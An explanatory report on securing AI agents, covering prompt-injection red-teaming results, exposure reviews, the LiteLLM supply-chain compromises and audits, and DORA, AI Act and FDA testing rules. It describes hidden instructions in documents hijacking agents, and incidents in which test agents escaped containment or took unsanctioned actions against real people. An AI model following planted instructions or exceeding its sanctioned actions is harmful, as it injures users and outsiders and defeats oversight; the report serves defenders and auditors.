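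Attacks that worked on more robust models usually worked on less robust ones too. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that robustness did not consistently follow capability, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack.

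Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 include a newer benchmark from the same series, with 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models. Against Opus 5, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the fixed set of attacks is open to the objection from CAISI's 2025 experiment.

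Anthropic also used an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. When the model could reason before acting, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but repeated attempts led to at least one success in 13 scenarios. Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them cut this to four. The attacker had practised on earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5, so one that did might succeed more often.

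Across 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Attempts at the same scenario are closely related, so it is safer to count scenarios than attempts. Counting scenarios gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on attack success with those safeguards, compared with about 0.2% if all 1,290 failed attempts are treated as independent. The 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios and attacks like the ones Anthropic chose.

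OpenAI has reported progress against known attacks too. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the success rate of one technique that inserts fake reasoning fell from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated attacker also got an office vending machine agent to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents, which required only the agent's ordinary power to set prices.

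Such figures date quickly because new models arrive so often. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed a later Anthropic model in November. An organisation should look for results on the exact model it uses, then test its own agent.

### What an exposure review of an agent should cover first

Like OWASP, *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends assuming that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A reviewer who accepts this can start with what the agent can do and leave the red team to test how easily the model follows such instructions.

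| Area | What the reviewer should list | How an ordinary-looking entry can become dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What each tool can read, change and send, and who can edit its description | A tool that only fetches web pages can send data out in the addresses it requests |
| Credentials | Keys, tokens and signed-in browser sessions, with the rights each one gives | A hijacked agent can use the user's rights on every site in the session |
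| Memory | What the agent keeps between sessions, who can add to it and how to erase it | An instruction saved on Monday can affect a payment on Friday |
| Approval points | Which actions wait for a person, and what that person sees | The agent may write the summary on which the person relies |
| Test environment | Outgoing connections, real accounts, disabled safeguards and live monitoring | An agent under test may contact people who never agreed to take part |

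Credentials need particular care because inventories often omit browser sessions. The director of the lettings agency might set up the assistant while signed in to the repairs system and forget that the assistant can now do anything a director can. A reviewer who looks only for stored passwords would miss this. Giving the assistant a separate account that can book repairs but not change bank details would also block the attack on the agency's payments.

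If the assistant saves a note to memory based on a hostile email, the note can keep affecting its behavior after the email is deleted. The reviewer should find out whether staff can see where each note came from, and whether one user's session can write notes that affect another's.

The screen that the approver sees at each approval point needs close review. In the competition, many attacks succeeded because the agent's final reply looked normal. The agency should ask for approval before the agent acts, and ordinary software, rather than the model, should display the actual recipient, amount or file. If the model writes the description, a hijacked model can describe a payment to a stranger as a routine refund.

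These lists are most useful when the reviewer looks for connections between them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI now uses AI models to search its own systems for such attack paths, including excessive permissions and unintended links between systems. A small firm could start with one page that lists every source of outside text on the left, every harmful action on the right, and the tools and accounts that connect them.

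### The test environment

OpenAI made those changes after its own agents got out of a test in 2026. Other organisations had similar trouble that year. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of agents' hacking abilities in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

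AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of containment. The developers' safety filters were off so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to finish within the rules. General security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic, but nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

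Other incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of NCSC, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the disclosures.

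AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task is solvable. A company that commissions a test of its own agent can ask for the same safeguards. It should also agree with the testers on who may stop the test and who will contact any outsiders the agent reaches.

Open internet access can also spoil test results. NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a public hacking challenge by looking up the answer online. But testing a browser agent properly requires websites for it to visit, and demonstrating the ChatGPT Agent attack required sites where the user had signed in. The lettings agency's testers could build copies of the repairs system and the bank's website, fill them with invented customers, and let the agent connect only to those copies.

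## LiteLLM: what a certificate did and did not show

The lettings agency's assistant also depends on software that the agency's testers would probably never examine. For instance, it might reach its language model through LiteLLM, the widely used open-source gateway in Shriki's scan, which connects to more than 100 models and often holds the keys to them. Customers can rarely inspect a supplier's internal procedures, so they ask for evidence that an auditor has inspected them. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM. The company behind LiteLLM was advertising two security certifications at the time of the first attack and had announced a new audit report six weeks before the second.

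### How a process audit works

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. It does not set a maximum attack success rate or specify how a model must respond to a hostile document.

If the lettings agency wants a certificate, it first defines the scope, which might be the assistant and the staff who run it. The certificate covers only that scope, so a customer should read the scope first.

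The agency then assesses its risks and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it left others out. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls for comparison, on subjects such as data, suppliers, impact assessment and the reporting of concerns. The agency could reasonably leave out some controls on developing models, because it doesn't develop any, but it would struggle to justify omitting those on suppliers, because it rents its model from one.

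Independent certification bodies, not ISO itself, issue certificates, normally after a two-stage audit. In the first stage, auditors read the agency's documents and decide whether the agency is ready. In the second, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. They might ask the office manager and a clerk separately who can change the system prompt, then compare both answers with the change log. The agency has to correct any serious failure they find before it can get the certificate. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full reassessment at the end.

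Auditors seldom have time to read every record, so they take samples. If staff skip the required approval for one change in five, an auditor who picks 25 changes at random from a long log has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one breach. But if one of 200 incident tickets concerns a leaked key that nobody cancelled, a random sample of 25 has a 12.5% chance of including it. Because sampling is much less reliable for finding single lapses than repeated ones, auditors should ask to see every record of the most dangerous kinds, such as those about leaked keys.

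### SOC 2 reports and technical tests

Software buyers, especially in the United States, more often ask for a SOC 2 report. In it, a company describes its own system and controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy.

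A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers one named platform "as of August 1, 2025". A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The AI company Goodfire wrote in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* that its audit had finished with "no exceptions identified", meaning that the auditor had found no case in which a tested control failed to work as described.

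| Document | Who issues it | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | Whether the AI management system within the scope meets the standard | Usually three years, with yearly surveillance |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Certification body | The same for information security in general | Usually three years, with yearly surveillance |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Accounting firm | Whether the described controls are suitably designed | One date |
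| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Accounting firm | Whether those controls also worked in practice | A past period, often three to twelve months |
| Penetration test report | Testers | What the testers could exploit in a defined system | The days of the test |

An auditor may ask for a penetration test report, usually to confirm that the test took place and that someone dealt with the findings. The auditor does not normally repeat the attacks.

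LLM Gateway, which offers a product similar to LiteLLM, tells customers that many large companies require a current Type II report before a supplier can handle their live data. This gives suppliers a strong commercial incentive to get a report quickly, but a weaker one to make sure the audit is demanding.

### The compromise of March 2026

Most Python projects download their components from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, and a second soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the computers it ran on and sent them to a web address that resembled the company's.

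The attackers probably got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March, as Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) recounts. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses that turned this into a compromise of LiteLLM:

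- The build system did not pin Trivy to a known version, so it ran the compromised one.
- Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could see secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived passwords for publishing releases.

The passwords let the attackers bypass the build system and upload their own packages directly to PyPI. The source code on LiteLLM's main branch never contained the malware, so someone who reviewed only that code would have missed it. Customers who used the company's official container image were not affected, because the image pinned its components.

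Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites another count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Both counts imply roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute, so they differ mainly because they are based on different periods of availability. PyPI hosts the packages and is probably the better source on how long they were available. Downloads also overstate the number of victims, since one company's build system may download the same package many times a day.

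The number of organisations affected is less certain. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that in August the security firm CloudSEK estimated more than 2,500, from stolen data that the attackers had left in public.

The malware was discovered largely by luck. It contained a bug that shut down a developer's computer, which led him to investigate, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026).

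### The certifications and the allegations against Delve

TechCrunch also found that on 25 March, the day after the attack, LiteLLM's website still advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern information security in general. LiteLLM was not advertising ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard.

LiteLLM had obtained both through Delve, a start-up that sells software and support for passing such audits. Delve was already facing accusations. An anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleged in *Delve* that customers mostly just accepted ready-made documents, that the company wrote assessments and test results in advance, and that it broke auditors' independence rules by in effect acting as the auditor.

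Delve denied this on 20 March, according to TechInformed. It said that it does not conduct audits or issue "fake" reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final opinions, and that customers can use their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests. Delve's founder also rejected the accusations, according to Briefly's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

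LiteLLM left Delve within a week of the attack. On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek both certifications again with Vanta, another compliance company, and would look for independent auditors.

### Was the audit sound, and would a sound one have helped?

The attack did not prove that the certifications were worthless, though many people treated it as proof. A company can be compromised even after passing a demanding audit, and a company that is never attacked may still have been passed by a careless auditor.

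There is little public evidence about whether LiteLLM's audit was sound. The accusations concern Delve's practices in general, and nobody has published the working papers from LiteLLM's audit. Ready-made documents are weak evidence either way, since small companies often start from templates. The important question is whether an independent person compared those documents with what the staff actually did. A customer can get some idea of this by asking for the full report, which in a Type 2 audit names the auditing firm and lists each test with its result, and can then check with the firm that it issued the report.

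Even a sound audit would probably not have prevented the March compromise. A good auditor could have found all three weaknesses by asking which outside tools ran during a build and what secrets they could read. Those questions fit within SOC 2, which covers access, changes and suppliers. But auditors mainly test the controls that a company has described, and they like to see that it scans its software for vulnerabilities before release. LiteLLM did this with Trivy, and an auditor might well have recorded the scan as a strength, even though the attackers later got in through the scanner.

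A periodic check was also unlikely to catch the problem in time, because Trivy was an ordinary, respected tool until five days before the attack. An audit could have helped only if it had led LiteLLM to pin Trivy's version or restrict access to the passwords beforehand, and the company might have accepted the risk instead.

A technical test might not have done better. A red team attacking the running gateway would have had no reason to look at the build system unless LiteLLM had asked it to try to publish a false release.

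### The second compromise

The company made real improvements after March. It pinned tools, separated the stages of its build system and began signing its releases so that customers could check where a release came from. On 8 September it announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new report. The announcement does not name the auditor, give the period covered or mention ISO 27001, which was part of the March plan.

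More than three months earlier, an employee had made a mistake that would lead to the next compromise. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how the employee accidentally published a configuration file on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform that the company used to run coding agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

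On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used it. The platform held an access token belonging to the owner of the GitHub account where the company keeps its code. The token had the owner's full rights, although the agents only needed to propose code changes. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, then tried to make the release system fetch a malicious package from elsewhere. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token.

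As a further safeguard, a release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. But that same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could release more often, and any engineer could now start a release with any other engineer approving it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway, though that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

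The malicious version appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. The security firm Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

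LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature gave customers no protection because it showed only that the release came from LiteLLM's system, which it did. The company first said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Wang's account suggests the controls were less independent than that, since the owner's token could override several of them.

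### What a process audit could have found

The October case is much better suited to a process audit than the March one. The company already knew that the key needed revoking, so the failure was in following up. An auditor who asked for a list of every credential exposed since the spring, with proof that each had stopped working, would have had a good chance of finding the key. A random sample of incidents might easily have missed it, and so might an audit that left out experimental projects. If staff had never written the task down, the auditor would have had no record of it to sample.

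The new SOC 2 audit may have covered the summer, when the key was still live. Without knowing the report's scope and period, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor missed the key or had no reason to look for it. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in October, so a report published in September could not have covered that change. An auditor could still have checked earlier how the company handled exceptions to its rules, including who had to approve them and when they expired.

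The company's response that day shows another kind of weakness. Staff noticed the malicious version shortly before 13:00 UTC, and PyPI had frozen it by 13:23. Removing the container images took until 14:20, partly because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the container registry. A process auditor could have found this problem in one interview by asking who could withdraw a release at 5 a.m. and when the company had last practised it.

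Red teams seldom see such things. They are pursuing one harmful outcome, so they have no reason to ask whether anyone fixed an old finding, whether anyone reviewed a supplier before staff began using its tool, or who owns a system that nobody has touched for months. If they get in through a forgotten key, their report will describe that key. An auditor can ask why nobody was responsible for cancelling keys, and the answer may explain several faults.

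Process audits are just as limited, because they can miss flaws in the software itself. After March, LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to examine the gateway. In their late-March update, Dholakia and Jaff wrote that, on the evidence so far, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. On 3 April the company disclosed a critical flaw that let attackers bypass the login when one optional feature was on, and in June it disclosed another bypass that worked under certain conditions. On 9 September, the day after the SOC 2 announcement, Shriki described a further flaw that made the gateway's connection for agent tools accept an arbitrary token as a valid login. People found these flaws by examining and attacking the software.

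### Linking audits of companies, models and products

*Auditing large language models*, a 2023 paper by Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi, proposes a way to connect the two kinds of work through three audits. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, including its risk management and lines of responsibility. A model audit tests the model before release for qualities such as robustness, truthfulness and information security. An application audit examines the design of a product built on the model and the product's effects on people once it is in use.

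The proposal's main idea is that each audit should inform the others. If a model audit finds that a model easily follows instructions hidden in documents, the auditors of a document assistant know what to test first. If several application audits find the same unreported fault, the governance auditors should ask how the developer handles complaints. The proposal covers ethical and social harms as well as security. It states that auditing cannot catch every harm and that few institutions existed to carry out such audits.

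LiteLLM does not fit neatly into the three layers because it is neither a model nor, for most customers, the finished product. In an application audit of the lettings agency's assistant, the auditors could treat the gateway as a supplier and ask for evidence about its releases, but only if they had listed it as a component. Auditors of the model's developer would have no reason to look at it. A fourth layer is probably unnecessary, as long as application auditors start from a complete list of components and ask for a governance audit of the most important ones.

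Later work has focused on how much auditors are allowed to see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send questions to a model will miss faults that they could find with access to its internal workings, documentation and development records. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, ranging from a time-limited examination to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Such levels would also help buyers of ordinary software, because a SOC 2 badge doesn't show how thorough the audit was.

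The lettings agency can apply linked audits on a small scale by passing its process auditor's findings to its technical testers. If the auditor finds a leaked key that nobody has cancelled, the agency should cancel it at once, then give the testers a new key with the same rights in a copy of the system and have them see how far they can get with it. At LiteLLM, testers working this way could have started from an experimental platform and gained the power to publish a release.

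## Banks and medical devices: combinations required by law

Unlike the lettings agency, which can choose its own security checks, banks and medical device makers must follow rules that prescribe some of theirs. In the European Union, financial firms must keep testing their systems while they use them. In the United States, a device maker must assemble much of its evidence before selling the device. An organisation could follow either set of rules carefully and still never test whether a hostile document can mislead its AI system.

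### A bank's regular tests

Suppose a large European bank uses an agent to help decide on personal loans. Applicants upload payslips and bank statements. The agent reads them, requests a credit report, looks up the bank's lending policy and recommends a decision, which a loan officer approves or rejects. The language model runs on a supplier's servers. An applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip, as the contractor did in the invoice.

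The main testing rules are in Articles 24 to 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 24 requires a risk-based testing programme. The testers may be insiders or outsiders but must be independent, and the firm must rank and fix the problems they find. All but the smallest firms must also run tests at least once a year on every computer system that supports a critical or important function. Broadly, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence. Personal lending probably qualifies at a bank that depends on it. The agent would then need testing every year as part of the lending system.

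Article 25, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 25*, lists a dozen or so kinds of test. The Austrian financial regulator, the FMA, says in its guidance, *DORA*, that these are only examples and that it does not expect every firm to carry out all of them.

| Test on the Article 25 list | What it can cover at the bank | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessments and scans | Servers, the upload form, the connection to the model | Whether a payslip can change the agent's advice |
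| Source code reviews and open source analyses | The bank's own code and the free components it uses | How the supplier's model behaves |
| Questionnaires and gap analyses | Procedures, responsibilities, suppliers' answers | Whether the answers are true |
| Scenario-based and end-to-end tests | The whole route from application to decision | Hostile documents, unless someone adds them |
| Penetration testing | Logins, permissions and web pages | The agent, if the scope ends at the website |

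The list is open, so the bank can add tests with hostile payslips or tests specific to retrieval. But Article 25 lists neither, and a bank that tested only its loan website could plausibly argue that it had met the yearly requirement. A supervisor might reply that the tests were not appropriate to the system.

Article 25 sets stricter rules for central securities depositories, which keep records of securities, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers, than it does for banks. These firms must carry out a vulnerability assessment each time before they deploy or redeploy a software application. DORA's general rules on managing changes also require banks to test them, but let the bank choose the type of test. A bank could replace the agent's model in February, check only that the new one handles ordinary applications, and wait until the yearly test in November to test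 it against attacks.

### Threat-led penetration tests

Selected firms must also undergo a threat-led penetration test (TLPT), a red team exercise on live systems that uses intelligence about real attackers. A financial authority supervises the test. Firms must usually repeat it at least every three years, though the authority can ask for more or fewer tests, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. Microenterprises are exempt, according to *Chapter IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules.

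The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. It covers banks that authorities class as systemically important, and members of their groups, unless the authority decides that a particular bank's risks do not justify a test. Authorities can also select other firms.

A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the systems. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how. The control team then picks at least three scenarios, and the testers pursue agreed objectives, called flags, for at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them the information or access they need to try the next step. Afterwards the testers and the defenders replay the attack together.

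The test may never include the credit agent. The bank proposes which functions to test, subject to the authority's approval, and considers factors such as financial stability and how easily another firm could replace the service. Payments would often rank above personal loans. Even if lending is included, all but one of the scenarios must be based on intelligence about real threats. The remaining scenario may use a threat that is still hypothetical. That could be the hijacking of a credit agent, but the bank would have to choose it over every other new threat it wanted to examine.

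The qualifications for testers leave a similar gap. The manager of an outside red team needs at least five years' experience, and the team needs skills such as exploit development and social engineering. A team could meet every requirement without having attacked a language model, so the bank should ask about that experience separately.

If the bank does include the agent, a TLPT can show whether loan officers who don't know about the exercise notice when the agent recommends a loan to an invented applicant. A test on a copy of the system would miss this. In a live test, however, hostile text that the testers leave in the agent's memory or document index could affect a real applicant months later. The regulation requires testers to remove malware and back doors when they finish, and the bank should also have them remove planted documents and saved notes.

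After the test, the bank must describe the root cause of each finding, propose a repair and name the staff or department responsible for it. A rule like that might have led LiteLLM to cancel its leaked key. At the end, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the bank carried out the test properly, but not that it withstood the attack.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies more directly to the agent. It classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains. An agent that assessed only companies would fall outside this category.

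Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists attacks they must resist where relevant: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not listed, though a payslip with a hidden instruction could reasonably count as an input designed to make the model err.

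Article 9 requires continuous risk management, including tests against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The Act leaves the figures to the organisation. The bank might decide that hostile payslips may change the agent's recommendation in no more than 1% of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit, testers would need about 300 attempts in a row that don't change the recommendation.

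Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as testing, data, suppliers and incidents. Banks can meet much of this duty through the internal governance rules they already follow. ISO/IEC 42001 covers some of the same topics, but a certificate does not by itself show compliance with the Act.

These duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts its own name on it. A bank that builds its own agent is a provider. When a bank buys a finished agent, the seller is normally the provider, and the bank has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, supervising the system and monitoring its operation. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the security tests.

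None of these duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, mainly because technical standards were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that launched its agent in November 2027 might therefore be exempt for some time, though it is unclear whether replacing the language model would count as a significant change.

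The standard that is meant to translate Article 15 into practical security requirements is still a draft. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the draft, prEN 18282, as open for public consultation until 30 July 2026. National standards bodies then have to address the comments and vote on a final text, and the European Commission has to accept it before firms can rely on it to show compliance. A bank can use the draft to plan its tests, but the draft is likely to change.

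### What the European Central Bank asked for in 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. On 7 July 2026, the chair of its Supervisory Board asked their chief executives for an action plan by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). She wanted banks to patch software faster, improve monitoring and check whether their suppliers were ready, starting with systems that outsiders can reach. Over the longer term, banks should replace outdated technology and practise recovering from attacks. She based the request on DORA's existing requirements. The ECB planned to discuss each plan with the bank and compare the plans to find common weaknesses (Buch, 2026; Euronews, 2026, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*).

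To give banks more time for repairs, the ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It was also willing to adjust inspections case by case. Delaying some of its process evidence for this purpose seems sensible, though supervisors will have to work with older answers until the new ones arrive.

Almost all of the request concerns attackers who use AI against ordinary systems. A criminal might use a model to find a flaw in the bank's remote-access software and write code to exploit it within hours. Faster patching reduces that danger whether or not the bank uses AI itself. Attacks on the bank's own AI require other defenses, because no patch fully protects a language model from prompt injection. The bank has to limit what the agent can do and measure how often such attacks work. The applicant with the doctored payslip can type the instruction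 by hand, but a criminal could also use AI to attack the bank's AI, for instance by having a model write thousands of different payslips.

Buch mentions banks' own use of AI only briefly. She suggests that risk limits should reflect this use, and that banks should assess AI security tools before relying on them. A bank could probably have submitted a satisfactory plan without mentioning its credit agent.

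DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator that does not set policy, separates the two problems more clearly. It covers attackers' use of AI under "speed" and the control of a firm's own agents under "authority". "Authority" includes both whether the firm permitted an agent's actions and what those actions led to. If the bank lets its agent recommend loans of up to €20,000, a check of permissions alone would find nothing wrong with fifty such recommendations for invented applicants.

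US regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The ECB and the Bank of England have reportedly been pressing mainly for better recovery plans.

### A medical device maker's file

Suppose a US company makes software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist. The software runs on a hospital's network, so US law calls it a cyber device. Before selling it, the company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities found later, evidence of processes that keep the device secure, and a list of the software's components, called a software bill of materials (SBOM).

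FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains what the agency expects. Its recommendations are not binding, and a company may satisfy the law in another way. They are far more specific than DORA's list of tests and include showing how the company's different pieces of evidence fit together.

The company might trace one danger through the file as follows:

- In the threat model, someone on the hospital network alters a scan before the software reads it. The FDA advises makers to assume that an attacker controls the network.
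- The risk assessment considers how easily an attacker could do this and how a patient might suffer. The company decides that the software should accept only scans with a valid digital signature.
- The SBOM shows that the software uses an outside library to open scans, and that the library has a published flaw. The company must assess that flaw too.
- Testers send altered scans to check the signature control. Penetration testers then look for a way around it, perhaps by sending a malformed file that exploits the library.

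A reviewer can follow the links in either direction. A threat without a test is a gap in the evidence, and a successful attack missing from the threat model suggests that the model is incomplete. The four kinds of engagement in the lettings agency's case could easily end up as four separate reports, so requiring links between them is one of the best features of the guidance.

The FDA also asks for penetration test reports with the details a buyer of security testing would want: the testers' expertise and independence, and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. The company should explain any finding it has not fixed, and should submit the original report if an outside firm did the testing. The recommended tests include a search for vulnerabilities that attackers could chain together.

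One part of the guidance does not fit well with AI testing. The FDA advises companies not to estimate the likelihood of an attack from past data, and to consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness. If a penetration tester succeeds once, the company should expect attackers to get better at the attack during the device's life. An attack success rate is still useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same conditions, but a company should not dismiss a dangerous attack because it worked only twice in a hundred attempts.

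### Planned changes to the model

The company may want to retrain its software twice a year on scans from new hospitals. If the FDA approved the device through its most demanding route, a change generally requires a supplement to the original application. To avoid filing repeated supplements, the company can use a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews in advance. Changes that follow the plan don't need a supplement as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

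Such a plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and the expected benefits and risks. The stroke company might promise to test each retrained version on the same 2,000 scans and release it only if it detects at least as many strokes as before without raising more false alarms. Adding a language model that writes reports for doctors would go beyond the plan. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. It issued another final version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

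The cybersecurity guidance treats changes separately. The FDA expects full documentation for a change that may affect security, such as a new network connection or a different update method. It considers a change "unlikely to impact cybersecurity" if, for example, the change alters an algorithm but not the architecture, software structure or connections. For these changes, the company can send much less, mainly an SBOM, any changes to its vulnerability plan, and an account of serious vulnerabilities.

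This makes sense for the network connection and the login, which retraining does not touch. It is less convincing for the model. Data from a new hospital could include scans that someone has tampered with, and the retrained model might fail on altered images that the old one handled correctly. The difference can be large with language models, as the hijacking competition showed. However, the FDA describes its examples as general, and it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

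A careful company can deal with this in its change control plan. It could check the origin of all new training data, test every new version on the same set of manipulated scans, and block the release of any version that fails. The company would then repeat a security test at every retraining, even though the cybersecurity guidance does not call for one.

More specific FDA guidance may come. The agency published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025, and MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that FDA still intended to finish it. FDA has put the final version in the lower-priority half of a list of planned guidance. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA was still asking for views on devices that use generative AI in August,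 when it issued a discussion paper on how to assess and monitor them (FDA, 2026).

### Whether compliance makes a complete programme

The rules require independent testers, someone responsible for repairs, and evidence that a supervisor or reviewer can question. Many organisations would not do all of this voluntarily. But the rules cover some areas better than others, so meeting them may not be enough, although sellers of compliance services have an interest in suggesting that it is.

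| Engagement | DORA, for a large bank | AI Act, for a high-risk system | US rules, for a connected device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure review | Scans and code reviews are listed examples | Security required, method left open | SBOM required, several vulnerability tests recommended |
| Focused red team | TLPT for selected firms | Not named | Penetration test recommended, but no covert attack on a live hospital |
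| Retrieval-specific test | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Process audit | Testing programme, repair plans and supervision | Quality management system | Quality management rules and a vulnerability plan |

The missing retrieval test matters because the bank's agent looks up internal documents. The bank could pass every yearly test even if its agent revealed one applicant's salary to another. General requirements for confidentiality and appropriate testing cover this danger, but they do not specifically require a permission test. The rules also do not specify how many times to repeat an attack whose result varies between attempts.

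A company that prepares only what the FDA's main guidance lists may face difficult questions during the review. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a sharp rise in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning. The law firm sells advice on such questions, but its account is plausible because the FDA has recognised AAMI CR515:2025, an industry report on the security of machine-learning devices.

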